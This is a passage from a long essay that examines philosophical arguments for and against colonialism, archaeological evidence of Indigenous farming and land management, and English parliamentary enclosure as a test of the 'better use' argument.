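The weakest step in Weltman's argument is the one from foreign rulers to immigrants. A woman may refuse to marry a man without having any right to stop him moving in next door, and a people might likewise have a right to refuse foreign rulers without having a right to keep out immigrants. Weltman concedes that the first right does not entail the second. He claims only that someone who supports both self-determination and open borders has more to explain. A reader who is not a cosmopolitan can keep the right to self-determination.

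Weltman takes his theory from Charles Beitz, who argued in 1979 that a colony has a right to independence insofar as independence would reduce injustice. Weltman admits it sounds odd to say that a colony has no right to independence if independence would not reduce injustice. The colony's claim to freedom then depends on a prediction of how well its own leaders would govern.

He points out that colonial subjects themselves often argued from the results of colonial rule. In 1930 the Indian National Congress declared for complete independence and charged Britain with ruining India "economically, politically, culturally, and spiritually". But the declaration opens by asserting that Indians, like any other people, have an inalienable right to freedom. Congress used the damage as a further reason for independence, and did not suggest that it would have accepted British rule had it been more competent.

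### Can a colonial state become rightful?

Weltman makes a different argument in another 2024 paper, *Colonialism Is Per Se Wrong Only If Colonialism Is Not Per Se Wrong*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, he starts from the fact that many of today's states grew out of colonies. Most of us think it would be wrong to colonize them now, because they have a right to govern themselves. He argues that some process must therefore have turned colonial states into rightful ones, which means there is a way to carry out colonialism that is not wrongful.

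One candidate for the process is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea of *supersession*. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, he explains that circumstances may change so much that an arrangement that was unjust when it began later matches what justice requires. He developed the idea for countries such as Australia and Canada, where millions of people now live on land that settlers took. Anyone who denies that the old injustices have lapsed or been repaired must explain what protects an unjustly founded state from a new colonizer, the problem Weltman raised about Guatemala.

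The last step of the dilemma does not follow. A kidnapped child may grow to love the family that took him, and by the age of twenty he may have every right to stay with them, but the kidnapping was still wrong. Similarly, a state may become legitimate long after a wrongful conquest without making the conquest right. To show that the conquest itself could be innocent, Weltman needs a colonizer that makes its rule rightful from the first day. He gives the example of immediate statehood for Hawaii, but Waldron's thesis cannot support that example because no circumstances have changed yet.

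The paper is a stronger objection to the view that colonial origins permanently taint a state. It also raises a problem for those who think colonial rule is wrong in itself, because a conqueror who expects his grandchildren's rule to be legitimate may think the wrong worth committing.

### Mill on despotism for improvement

John Stuart Mill worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He made exceptions for children and for whole peoples he considered to be in their "nonage". He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern barbarians, "provided the end be their improvement" and it really did improve them. Until people could improve through free and equal discussion, he thought the best they could hope for was to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne.

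Mill's second condition is stricter than Vitoria's demand that a guardian act for the welfare of his wards, since good intentions alone would not satisfy it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill warned that one people might keep another as a "human cattle farm", and that voters in England knew too little about India to govern it, so he wanted trained administrators to govern instead. But he also argued there that people become fit for self-government partly by taking part in it. A despot who follows Mill's advice denies his subjects that practice, and can then cite their inexperience as a reason to stay.

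Weltman thinks that Mill, as a utilitarian, should have opposed colonialism because it destroyed so much well-being. But they disagree about more than the facts of India. Mill thought civilized peoples had a right to rule barbarous ones, but not the reverse. Weltman asks only which government would be more just, so his examples allow Afghans to colonize Colorado.

### Gilley and Biggar on the record

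Bruce Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University, claimed in *The case for colonialism* (2017) that Western colonialism was "objectively beneficial and subjectively legitimate" in most of the places where it existed. Fifteen members of the editorial board of *Third World Quarterly*, which published the article, resigned in protest, and the journal withdrew it after threats of violence against the editor. The journal of the National Association of Scholars, an American academic group, reprinted it in 2018.

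Gilley counts colonial rule as beneficial if people did better under it than they would have without it. He credits it with schools, public health, roads, fairer taxes and the end of slave-trading. His most detailed example is Guinea-Bissau in West Africa, where Amílcar Cabral began a guerrilla war against Portugal in 1963. The Portuguese had quadrupled rice production, to a peak of 182,000 tons. By 1980, six years after independence, production had fallen to 80,000 tons. Life expectancy rose by 0.73 years per calendar year in the late colonial period, but by only 0.3 years per calendar year after independence.

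These figures describe bad outcomes, but they do not measure what Gilley set out to measure. He compares Portuguese rule with the government that followed it, whereas his own test requires a comparison with a Guinea-Bissau that Portugal never ruled. He also counts the war, which displaced a quarter of the population, among the harms of anti-colonialism, even though Portugal could have ended it at any time by leaving.

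Gilley lists countries that, he says, had no significant colonial history and so can show what would have happened without colonial rule. They include Libya, which Italy invaded in 1911 and held until the Second World War, and Haiti and Guatemala, which France and Spain had ruled for generations. Haiti and Guatemala became independent before or near the start of the period he defends, which runs from the early nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth, but both had still been colonized, so they cannot show how a country fares if nobody colonizes it.

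Moore's discussion of reparations helps explain why such comparisons go wrong. Almost everyone, including the descendants of the colonized, is better off now than people were in the fifteenth century, but advances in science and medicine may account for much of that. Moore would ask instead how people would have fared under a more just and less exploitative order. Gilley asks how they would have fared without colonial government, and one alternative he mentions is "an ungoverned non-colonial encounter with the West". If European traders and adventurers would otherwise have plundered a country, a European governor may well have been an improvement, but it is odd to credit Europe with protecting people from a threat that also came from Europe.

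Gilley judges the legitimacy of colonial rule by what people did. Millions sent their children to colonial schools, moved to areas under closer colonial rule, reported crimes to the police and joined colonial armies. This is decent evidence that they preferred a school to no school. It is much weaker evidence that they thought the government had a right to rule, since people can use a government's services without accepting its authority as legitimate. Gilley also quotes Patrice Lumumba, later the Congo's first prime minister, praising Belgium for restoring Congolese dignity in a book that Gilley dates to 1962. Lumumba had died the year before, and he wrote the book in the 1950s while he was a prisoner of the Belgian colony.

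Other critics attacked Gilley's use of his sources. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva criticizes his methodology and his reading of the existing research. The historian Berny Sèbe, whom Gilley cites on the revived reputations of colonial founders in Africa, answered in Cato Unbound's *Case against Historical Anachronism* (2017) that Las Casas's descriptions of violence should cure anyone of nostalgia. Sèbe acknowledges that Gilley is defending a later period, so Gilley's case, even if it were sound, would not vindicate the settlers of Virginia or Massachusetts, who relied most on the better-use argument.

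Some of the later record is just as hard to defend. In 2013 the British government expressed regret for the torture of detainees during its 1950s campaign in Kenya and agreed to compensate more than 5,000 Kenyans. Gilley still calls the evidence against the campaign "wobbly" and asks scholars to show that its brutalities were not a proportionate response. Asking critics for proof reverses Vitoria's rule, which put the burden on whoever would displace people in peaceable possession.

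The theologian Nigel Biggar is more cautious in *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* (2023). He admits that the British Empire did serious wrongs, including slavery and the unjust displacement of native peoples, but denies that racism or greed was essential to it, and gives much weight to Britain's later campaign against the slave trade. The American Mind (2024) called the book an "antidote" to ideological history. The historian Alan Lester objected that Biggar had used evidence selectively. Even on Biggar's account, Britain's suppression of the trade in the nineteenth century could not compensate the people British ships had carried across the Atlantic in the eighteenth.

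Gilley also proposes new colonies, and says they would need the consent of the colonized. But he says that in the early stages a colonizer can show its legitimacy without a vote, by winning "compliance from key actors" and getting the job done. Cortés could have met that standard, so the consent requirement is a smaller concession than it seems under Weltman's definition of colonialism as control without consent.

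### If the benefits were real

A critic who objects only to results has to withdraw the objection if the results were good and the colonized received a fair share. If Gilley were right about Guinea-Bissau, the country might have failed Beitz's test for independence in 1974, however many of its people wanted to govern themselves. Weltman would dispute the history, but he could not reply that the decision belonged to the people of Guinea-Bissau.

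Moore objects that this view would excuse a kind colonizer. She thinks he still wrongs his subjects, just as a kind master wrongs his slave, and she treats the injustice of colonialism, like that of slavery, as a fixed point from which moral theories should start. She also imagines a colony whose foreign rulers exploit it until independence, when local elites take over and exploit it just as much. "Has nothing changed?" she asks. Someone who thinks colonialism was wrong only because it was exploitative would have to say that nothing has.

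Weltman replies that we may have the intuition that colonialism is terrible in itself simply because every colony we know of was terrible. He warns that by the same reasoning we would have to condemn almost every form of government. He could add that slavery is a poor comparison, because nobody can own a person and also treat her as an equal, but Canada could give every annexed American a vote. This would rebut the comparison with slavery better than it would answer Moore's question, because the Americans would still have lost their own country.

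Weltman also has a strong counter-example. Suppose the government of Colorado were committing genocide against its Indigenous inhabitants, and the Afghan settlers overthrew it and protected the victims. Anyone who says that colonialism is always wrong seems to be defending the murderers' right to govern themselves. Less extreme cases have occurred, since independence has sometimes left people under a local tyrant. In Guinea-Bissau, for example, the secret police filled three mass graves with dissidents.

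But stopping a genocide and governing the country afterwards are different acts, and a defender of self-determination can permit the first without the second. The victims may have asked for rescue, and the killers have no right to refuse it on their behalf. Once the killing has stopped, the survivors can decide who governs them. If they cannot yet hold a vote, the rescuers may have to keep order for a time, which Stilz allows. She would not let them stay merely because they govern better than the survivors would. Weltman counts her as an ally because she permits some foreign rule, but they still disagree on this point.

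## Evidence that Indigenous peoples farmed and managed the land

The better-use argument starts from the factual claim that the holders left their land idle. Calling the land waste did not prove this, since inhabited land could count as waste too. Archaeologists and ecologists have found that in most of the places they have studied, people lived from the land and changed it to get more from it. Their methods ranged from large fields of maize to pruned hazel trees and eel ponds, though in some regions they farmed very little.

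### The native crops of eastern North America

People in eastern North America grew crops for thousands of years before maize reached them from Mexico. *The sleeping crops of eastern North America* (Mueller, 2025) reviews a century of research on these plants. They include sunflowers, squash and several small-seeded species that most farmers would now treat as weeds, such as goosefoot, sumpweed, erect knotweed and little barley.

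Much of the evidence comes from flotation, a method archaeologists adopted in the 1960s. They stir excavated soil into water, and seeds and other plant remains float free. They have done this at thousands of sites, so the heartland of these crops, in the Mississippi basin, has one of the world's richest records of ancient plants. Radiocarbon dates show that people cultivated the crops from about 7,000 years ago. Many archaeologists at first doubted that anyone had planted such small seeds, but changed their minds when the seeds turned up in ancient human faeces and in storage places.

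Domestication, in which cultivation changes the plant itself, came later. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* dates its beginning to about 5,000 years ago, and *Ancient DNA reveals the timing and persistence of organellar genetic bottlenecks* reports that people grew squash, goosefoot, sumpweed and sunflowers as a group from about 4,000 years ago. A wild plant on a riverbank benefits from producing some seeds that sprout at once and others that wait in the soil, because a summer flood may kill the early seedlings. If people store the seed, sow it above the flood line and thin out the smallest seedlings, the seeds that wait lose their advantage. Over time the crop produces larger seeds with thinner protective coverings, which archaeologists look for as signs of domestication.

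When Mueller and her colleagues grew wild knotweed and goosefoot in gardens, the harvests resembled the ancient crops more closely than they resembled their wild parents, although the plants had no time to evolve. Some of what looks like domestication may therefore be a plant's response to light and space. This makes domestication harder to date but does little to weaken the case for cultivation, since somebody had to weed to give the plants that light and space.

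Maize reached the northeast by about 2,300 years ago and the middle Ohio valley by about 1,400 years ago. By roughly 1,100 years ago it was becoming an important crop across most of the region. When Europeans arrived, most communities were growing several kinds of maize, beans, squash and sunflowers in the same fields.

Indigenous peoples also managed land they did not plant. Old maps of tree cover and layers of ancient pollen suggest that people had been burning forests for about 3,000 years, which favoured oaks and hickories and so produced more nuts. Fire also seems to have kept prairie open well to the east of the Great Plains, where, given the climate, trees would otherwise have grown. On the floodplains, Mueller finds no clear sign that farmers built levees or canals to grow food. The same societies built enormous earthworks for other purposes, so she thinks they chose not to. They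 planted crops that could tolerate some flooding, which preserved the backwaters where they caught fish and waterfowl. An English visitor might easily have mistaken such a riverbank for waste land.

Mueller's evidence has two gaps. Seeds survive well in the ground, but hardly anyone has studied how management changed the nut trees, fruits and roots that supplied much of the food. The record is also richest far inland from the first English colonies. Some native crops, such as knotweed, had gone out of cultivation by about the time Europeans arrived, so settlers can hardly be blamed for not noticing fields of them.

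### Raised fields in northern Michigan

Sixty Islands, on the Menominee River in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, is the most complete ancient farming site in the eastern half of the United States. It lies near the northern limit of maize, in an area where archaeologists expected little farming. Researchers had assumed that the ancestors of the Menominee mainly gathered wild rice, according to Science News' *Precolonial farmers thrived in one of North America’s coldest places*.

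The Menominee tribal authorities invited a Dartmouth College team led by the archaeologist Madeleine McLeester to survey an area in Michigan. In May 2023, the team flew a drone over 330 acres, using lidar, which maps the ground with laser pulses and can detect low features under a forest. The maps showed clusters of parallel ridges, 4 to 12 inches high, running in many different directions, as though individual farmers had laid out their own plots. In August, the team dug into three ridges and dated the charcoal in them. Farmers had first built the ridges around the year 1000 and rebuilt them for about 600 years. They had brought in soil from wetlands, and the charcoal and broken pottery suggest that they also composted household waste. Dartmouth's *Archaeologists Find Intensive Indigenous Farming in Michigan* (2025) quotes McLeester as saying that the system is ten times the size previously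 estimated.

Ridges made it possible to grow maize so far north. McLeester, Anastasio and Grignon explain in *Enduring Legacies of Agriculture* (2023) that a raised bed absorbs more sunlight than flat ground and lets frost drain away, which lengthens the growing season. It also holds moisture and nutrients. But the beds needed regular repair, especially after winter. Farming this way was tilling and planting, even by Locke's definition.

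The dates come from only three ridges, though all three had much the same history. Farmers may have worked different patches at different times, so the survey does not show that they farmed 330 acres in any one year. The team also has not yet found the villages where most of the farmers lived. McLeester suggests that such ridges once covered much of the eastern United States. She reasons that if people farmed this intensively in a cold place with poor soil, they probably did so in easier places too. That is plausible, but later ploughing and building have destroyed most of the evidence that could confirm it.

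Forest now covers the ridges at Sixty Islands, but forest can be a poor guide to how people once used the land. McLeester, Anastasio and Grignon counted plants on and off the old beds at three other sites, all on the Menominee Reservation in Wisconsin. One was a village dating from around 1000 to 1200, with more than a thousand pits that archaeologists interpret as storage, mostly for crops. The beds had fewer species than the surrounding ground at two sites and more at the third, although the team had expected them to have left a clear mark on the vegetation. Someone walking through those woods could not tell from the plants that they had once been fields.

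### Gardens in British Columbia

Anthropologists have long described the peoples of the Pacific Northwest as fishers, hunters and gatherers who did not cultivate plants. Lyons, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) argue against this description in *Were the Ancient Coast Salish Farmers?*, based partly on a garden found during roadworks near Vancouver, on the territory of the Katzie First Nation. An archaeological firm owned by the Katzie excavated the garden. The crop was wapato, a wetland plant whose starchy tubers people ate through the winter.

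The Manitoban's *Nearly 4,000-year-old garden found in British Columbia* (2017) reports the discovery of 3,768 wapato tubers and wooden digging tools with fire-hardened tips. Radiocarbon dates from the tools suggest that the garden is about 3,800 years old and that people abandoned it about 3,200 years ago. The gardeners had laid a pavement of closely packed stones under the plot, which kept the tubers from growing downward, according to CTV News' *B.C. archeological site offers look at gardening 3,800 years ago*. Archaeology Magazine's *Ancient Wetland Garden Found in the Pacific Northwest* (2016) notes that the wapato was not a domesticated variety, so the pavement is the best evidence that people gardened here rather than just gathering wild tubers.

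Smithsonian Magazine's *Northwest's Earliest Garden Discovered in British Columbia* reports that the wetland turned acidic and dried up soon after people left. Debbie Miller, one of the excavators, takes this as a sign that gardening had kept the wetland healthy. But the gardeners may have left because the wetland was already drying, and nobody can check because a public road now covers the site. Lyons and colleagues write that the Katzie cultivated wapato for millennia. However, people abandoned this garden some 3,000 years before British settlers arrived, so this one plot cannot show what the Katzie were doing in the nineteenth century.

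The woods beside old villages provide evidence from closer to that time. In *Historical Indigenous Land-Use Explains Plant Functional Trait Diversity* (2021), Armstrong, Miller and colleagues studied four groups of villages in British Columbia, two Ts'msyen and two Coast Salish. People had lived in them for more than 2,000 years, until smallpox, wage work and other effects of colonization emptied them in the late 1800s. The researchers counted plants in 46 plots, each five metres square. Some plots were in what they call *forest gardens*, patches of fruit and nut trees next to the remains of houses. The others were in conifer forest on similar soils, at least about 300 metres from the villages.

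The forest gardens had more species than the conifer forest, and their plants had larger seeds and depended more on animals to spread them. Ten species appeared significantly more often in the gardens, and eight of them bear edible fruit that people could store. The ten have never been found growing together away from an archaeological site. At two of the villages, hazelnut and Pacific crabapple grew outside their natural range, so people probably brought them there. These patterns were still visible about 150 years after people stopped tending the plants.

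The survey cannot show when people planted the gardens or how much they planted on purpose. Some bushes may have sprouted from discarded food, although that would not explain the burning, weeding and pruning that other researchers have documented along this coast. The plots also lay right beside houses, so they reveal little about how people used the rest of their territory. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the peoples of the Pacific Northwest "did not develop agriculture per se" before Europeans came.

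This evidence has a practical use in Canada, where a First Nation claiming title to land must show that it occupied that land. Popular Science's *‘Forest gardens’ planted by Canada’s Indigenous people before the 1800s* quotes a Supreme Court justice as requiring proof of "a strong presence on or over the land claimed". Colonial governments often saw no such presence where nobody ploughed or kept cattle. A stand of crabapples far outside their normal range is at least a sign that someone was there and planning several years ahead.

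### Southern New England

The evidence of farming is much thinner in southern New England, where the Puritans used the better-use argument. *Conservation implications of limited Native American impacts in pre-contact New England* (Oswald, Foster and colleagues, 2020) reports on mud cores from the beds of 21 lakes, most of them along the coast from Long Island to Cape Cod. Pollen and charcoal from the surrounding country settle in a lake in layers, so a core records which plants grew nearby and how much burned. Thirteen cores go back at least 9,600 years, and the other eight cover the past 1,600 to 2,000 years.

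If people had opened up the forest on a large scale, charcoal and the pollen of grasses and ragweed should have increased when there were more people. The number of archaeological sites and dated finds suggests two peaks in population, one between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago and the other between 1,500 and 500 years ago. Neither peak had a detectable effect across the region as a whole. Charcoal increased in four of the thirteen older records during the first peak, and in two of the full set of 21 during the second. It was high across the region only during a dry period that ended 8,000 years ago and after Europeans arrived. The pollen shows closed forest for most of the last 8,000 years, until colonists and their descendants cleared between 40 and 80 per cent of the land.

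The archaeological record of farming is sparse too. In a later article, *Contextualizing European snapshots of post-contact southern New England*, Oswald and colleagues write that people there grew maize for hundreds of years before contact without making it a staple. They find no evidence of permanent villages or of the intensive farming that other peoples practised. People moved with the seasons within well-established homelands and ate deer, fish, shellfish, acorns and many kinds of plants.

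In one of several replies to the study, *Re-evaluating “Conservation Implications of Native American Impacts”*, Armstrong, Lepofsky and colleagues accept the evidence from the cores but think the study infers too much from it. People who burned the brush around a village or cleared a path for hunting were not trying to change a whole region, and their fires might leave no trace in a lake. Pruning and transplanting leave no charcoal. The critics also cite land surveys from the late 1600s onward, which recorded many trees that do well after fire.

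Oswald and colleagues argue convincingly that a warmer climate explains the oak forests of southern New England better than burning does. These forests were already distinct from those further north by 8,000 years ago, when there were few people and fires were becoming less common. Oswald and colleagues have more difficulty answering the point about small fires. People lived intensively and for a long time at Black Pond on Martha's Vineyard, yet the core shows no increase in fire or open ground in the last few thousand years. They take this as evidence that the inhabitants changed the forest very little, but it could equally mean that a lake core can fail to record a busy settlement on the lake's own shore.

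The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Oswald and colleagues accept that people changed the land locally. Their maps show hunting, fishing and plant gathering over much of the coast, so people were certainly using the land. But southern New England is a poor example for a critic of the Puritans who relies on farming alone, because most of the region before contact would have failed Locke's test of tilling and planting.

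### Eels and the dispute over *Dark Emu*

In south-west Victoria, Australia, the Gunditjmara people dug channels and built walls on an old lava flow to trap eels. The Conversation's *The detective work behind the Budj Bim eel traps World Heritage bid* describes several rounds of research at the site. In the 1970s Peter Coutts surveyed the works at Lake Condah and found hundreds of metres of channels and dozens of dam walls. Building them had meant moving many hundreds of tonnes of basalt. He also recorded C-shaped stone foundations, which he took for houses. Later, Heather Builth mapped the walls along a nearby creek and used a computer to model the flow of water. She concluded that the walls had formed ponds that held eels of different ages, and called the system aquaculture. The Gunditjmara could not breed the eels, which reproduce far away in the Coral Sea, but they could keep more of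 them alive and within reach for most of the year.

In *Phased redevelopment of an ancient Gunditjmara fish trap*, McNiven, Crouch and colleagues (2015) excavated one group of traps and dated charcoal from the sediment that had filled a channel. The charcoal suggests that people first dug the channel at least 6,600 years ago, but the basalt walls found there are only about 600 to 800 years old. The evidence for trapping eels therefore goes back much further than the evidence for keeping them in ponds. Popular accounts tend not to distinguish between the two. For example, Australia's nuclear science agency, ANSTO, publicised the dating in *Research supported World Heritage listing for Aboriginal site*, which repeats UNESCO's description of the channels, weirs and dams as the base of Gunditjmara society "for six millennia".

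Bruce Pascoe made Budj Bim and places like it famous in *Dark Emu* (2014), which sold more than 260,000 copies. He argued that many Aboriginal people sowed, harvested and stored crops, built substantial houses and baked bread from ground seed, and that Australians should stop calling them hunter-gatherers. He drew mainly on the journals of explorers and early settlers, who described these things without always recognising their significance.

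The anthropologist Peter Sutton and the archaeologist Keryn Walshe replied to Pascoe in *Farmers or Hunter-gatherers?* (2021). Harris (2021) reported that they accused him of using unsourced material and quoting selectively. According to Crikey's *Welcome to the fish trap* (2021), they also argued that he had no evidence for the systematic planting and large-scale storage that farming would require. The Conversation's review, *Farmers or Hunter-Gatherers?*, adds the complaint that he implied exceptional practices were common across the continent. Budj Bim is a fair example of an exceptional case, since few Aboriginal peoples lived on a lava flow with a reliable supply of eels.

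Pascoe's defenders think his critics attacked claims he did not make. A commentator in *Pearls and Irritations*, an Australian public affairs journal, points out that *Dark Emu* is a short popular book and does not say that every Aboriginal people farmed in the European way. But Sutton, Walshe and Darmangeat (2023), in *Agriculteurs ou chasseurs-cueilleurs ?*, read it as calling for "a drastic revision" of how people see Aboriginal society before colonization. The historian Bill Gammage partly sided with Pascoe, and Walshe replied that Gammage had overlooked the importance of science in judging such a book.

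Sutton and Walshe have the better case on the narrow question of farming. Gathering and grinding wild grain is not agriculture, however skilfully people do it, and a few striking sites cannot represent a whole continent. The two describe Aboriginal people as knowing their country intimately and travelling purposefully to places where they expected food and water. The Conversation's *How the Dark Emu debate limits representation of Aboriginal people in Australia* explains that Sutton and Walshe call them "hunter-gatherers-plus" because they changed their surroundings and also did elaborate spiritual work to keep the country productive. In Sutton and Walshe's view, this way of life was at least as complex as farming.

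Both books therefore contradict the claim that Australia was unused, but in different ways. Pascoe raises Aboriginal people's standing by presenting them as closer to farmers, as Las Casas had raised the Indians' by ranking their religion above that of the Greeks. This still ranks farmers above other peoples, so evidence that there was less farming than Pascoe thought seems to weaken the claim to the land. Australian law does not require that inference. People from the Murray Islands, who did keep gardens, brought the *Mabo* case, but the High Court based native title on a people's own laws and customs and applied it to the mainland as well.

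### What colonizers could have known

English readers could learn about Indigenous farming before England had a lasting colony in America. Thomas Harriot, who spent a year at Roanoke in the 1580s, published an account of how the people there planted maize and beans. John White, the expedition's artist, painted the village of Secotan with its maize at three stages of growth. An engraving of the painting came out in 1590, a century before Locke's *Second Treatise*.

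The settlers at Jamestown and Plymouth survived on Indian corn and knew firsthand that Indigenous peoples farmed. The Plymouth colonists knew this before they had spoken to any Indians. *Mourt's Relation* (1622), the colony's own account, describes how a party exploring Cape Cod in November 1620 dug up baskets of buried maize and took some for seed. The colonists then built their town on land that the Patuxet people had cleared and planted until an epidemic killed most of them a few years earlier.

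Oswald and colleagues warn against applying such accounts to earlier centuries. By 1620, European diseases and trade had already disrupted life along the coast, and people were living closer together and depending more on farming than their ancestors had. This is a good reason to distrust the accounts as evidence about 1400, but it does not help the colonists, who had to deal with the country as they found it, and maize was already growing there.

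The leaders of Massachusetts did not deny that Indigenous people had fields. In 1629 John Winthrop wrote that the natives "inclose no land" and had no settled dwellings or tame cattle to improve it with. He concluded that the English could take the rest if they left the inhabitants enough for their use. A Massachusetts law of 1633 recognised the Indians' right to any land they had improved "by subduing the same". The colony was therefore claiming the woods and meadows between the fields. Evidence that Indigenous people grew more maize would have reduced the area the colony could claim, but it would not have refuted the argument for taking unimproved land.

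In the early 1630s Roger Williams, a minister who later founded Rhode Island, wrote a treatise denying that the king's charter could give the colonists land that belonged to the Indians. The treatise has not survived, but his opponent John Cotton, a minister in Boston, described the dispute in a reply published in 1647. According to Cotton, Williams argued that the Indians hunted over the whole country and burned the undergrowth once or twice a year to make hunting easier. Williams compared this land to the great parks of English noblemen and the great forests of the king, which were kept only for game but which nobody could lawfully take. He concluded that nobody could lawfully take the Indians' hunting grounds either.

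Cotton answered that noblemen held more land than other people but also did more service to church and commonwealth, and that they used their parks for timber, tame animals and tenants' houses as well as for hunting. He added that English towns did not disturb the Indians' hunting, and that the colonists paid the Indians something if they complained. Finally, he did not think people had a just title to so vast a continent if they made no improvement of millions of acres except "to burn it up for pastime".

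His first answer implies that a lord could lose his park by ceasing to be useful, but no English court took one away for that reason. The second is a factual claim, and evidence from elsewhere in eastern North America counts against it, because Indigenous peoples there also gathered nuts, fruit, roots and medicines from the woods where they hunted. The payments are also a problem for Cotton, because if the Indians had no title to the hunting grounds, it is unclear what the colonists were paying for, although they may only have wanted to keep the peace.

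Cotton's last answer accepts Williams's facts but describes them differently. Williams had said that the Indians burned the woods to hunt, which is how they fed themselves. Cotton called this hunting a pastime, as it would have been for an English gentleman. Modern research has, if anything, made the facts less favourable to Williams. The lake cores do not support the idea that Indians burned all the undergrowth in the country every year, though small brush fires might not show up in them. But Cotton did not dispute the burning, and he would have rejected the Indians' title to the land even if they had burned every acre every year.

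In July 1841 George Augustus Robinson, Chief Protector of Aborigines, came across a network of trenches and banks near Mount William in Australia, north of Gunditjmara country. He estimated that it covered at least 15 acres, thought it resembled "the work of civilized man", and found that Aboriginal people had built it to catch eels. According to The Conversation, some settlers disregarded his report, and others credited the trenches to an imaginary superior race that they said had lived in Australia before Aboriginal people came. Archaeologists did not examine such works closely until the 1970s.

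Ignorance was a better excuse for some colonizers than for others. A farmer in Victoria in 1850 may never have heard of the eel works. Locke, however, owned travel books that described Indigenous farming, and the Plymouth colonists had eaten Indigenous corn. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have known that the fields at Sixty Islands were 600 years old, but colonists could still see that Indians planted maize.

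### Used, and used better

The colonizers' first premise was that Indigenous peoples left their land unused or used it poorly. In every region described here, the evidence refutes the claim that the land was unused. That includes southern New England, whose people farmed the least of the maize-growing peoples. The maize growers' fields also meet Locke's own test.

Archaeological evidence gives less support to claims over land beyond the fields. An excavated garden shows that people used the garden, and lidar can find ridges but not a family's autumn hunting range. Under Locke's rule, the Katzie might own a wapato bed and the Gunditjmara a set of ponds, while the surrounding country stayed open to settlers. A claim to that country needs a broader test, such as Simmons's, under which a people can own a place by building its life around it. The forest gardens, and the knowledge of country that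 Sutton and Walshe describe, are good evidence under that test, but they do not show that the test is right or answer Vattel's complaint about surplus land.

These studies also don't refute the claim that the holders used their land poorly and that settlers would use it better. None set out to compare what the Menominee or the Katzie got from an acre with what a European farmer would have got, and any such comparison depends on whether it counts fish and deer along with grain. A settler could still have argued that his wheat would feed more people than acorns and eels did, and in some valleys he might have been right.

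## English enclosure, where the claim of higher yields was partly true

From about 1750 to 1830, Parliament passed more than 5,000 Acts that ended shared rights over English land and divided it into private farms. The landowners who promoted these *enclosures* called them improvement, the word colonists used in America. But the landowners were of the same country and race as the people enclosure harmed, and they may well have been right that the land would produce more. Enclosure can therefore show what is still wrong with the better-use argument when some of its facts are true.

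### Rights over other people's land

In 1750 more than a third of English parishes still had land that nobody held as private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes one such parish, Barton-upon-Humber. Its farmers owned strips scattered across three large open fields. The fields were surrounded by riverside meadows, pastures for cows and horses, an upland common and a marsh that people called waste.

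Villagers had *common rights* (rights to use land without owning it) over all this. They could graze animals on the fields after harvest, cut turf and gorse for fuel, and dig clay, stone and sand. *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire* explains that everyone who occupied even a very small holding in the open fields could use the common pasture, but only some cottagers could. In forests, fens and other parishes with large wastes, people with no land gathered wood and gorse.

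Most villages limited the number of animals each household could put on the common and fined people who exceeded the limit. These rules seem to have worked reasonably well. Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, calculated from farm accounts that a farmer would pay about six shillings more in rent for an acre that came with the right to graze one sheep on a common. Farmers would have been unlikely to pay that much if overgrazing had ruined the pasture.

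### How Parliament enclosed a parish

Landowners had been enclosing land bit by bit for centuries, but before Parliament became involved, they could enclose a whole parish only if they all agreed. Locke's rule for English commons was even stricter because it required the consent of all the commoners. Acts of Parliament removed the need for unanimity among landowners.

The promoters of an enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a Bill and pinned a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays. They sent Parliament a list of the parish's landowners, with the value of each holding and whether its owner supported the Bill, opposed it or was neutral. A committee, usually made up of MPs from the same county or a neighbouring one, checked the Bill against Parliament's rules and heard objections. About one Bill in five failed. Parliament expected the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land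 by value to support the Bill, though it set no official figure until 1836 and sometimes accepted less. A few large owners could therefore outvote many small ones, and people who used the common without owning land did not appear on the list.

Once the Act had passed, commissioners, usually three, came to the parish with a surveyor. They heard claims, decided which to accept, and gave each successful claimant a compact block of land, called an *allotment*, in place of his strips and common rights. At Kingston Deverill this took just over three years. Objectors could appeal to a court. Heldring and colleagues report that historians now find little corruption in the process, and one leading authority thought the commissioners almost excessively careful about the law.

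That care protected only people who could prove a legal right. *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (Humphries, 1990) quotes the historian J. D. Chambers, who observed that labourers who used the commons only by custom do not appear in the commissioners' awards. At Barton, by contrast, George and Sarah Uppleby owned the tithes, a tax on the parish's farm output, and the commissioners gave them land in exchange. After enclosure, the Upplebys and two other large owners who had pushed for it held 63 per cent of the parish.

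Enclosure was also expensive. Heldring and colleagues cite an average cost of at least £12 an acre for surveys, lawyers, roads and fences. A farmer with twenty acres would have had to pay £240 at once, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Some owners who received a fair allotment probably had to sell it to pay for the enclosure.

### Arthur Young changes his mind about the poor

Arthur Young, the best-known writer on improvement, toured England recording crops, rents and wages and later became secretary of the Board of Agriculture. In an early defence of enclosure, he counted its opponents' prejudices among the "absurdities that never die". Other improvers argued that enclosure would even make the tenant's work easier. *An Enquiry into the Reasons for and against Inclosing the Open Fields*, a pamphlet of 1767, mocked the landlord who proposed "humanely to turn him out of his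 living, in order to save him trouble".

By 1801 Young was worried about the labourers. His pamphlet of that year, *An inquiry into the propriety of applying wastes*, proposed using waste land to support the poor better, which most enclosers had not considered. In his 1808 report on enclosures he complained that cottagers had lost the pasture for their cows, and he urged that each settlement should include small plots for them. He still believed that enclosure produced more wheat, and the same report put the gain in yields at 50 per cent.

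### How much more the land produced

The gain in yields is hard to measure by comparing enclosed parishes with open ones, because landowners chose whether to apply for an Act. Those who had already enclosed much of their land privately had less to gain from an Act and were less likely to apply. The comparison still counts their farms as unenclosed, which makes the Acts look less effective than they were.

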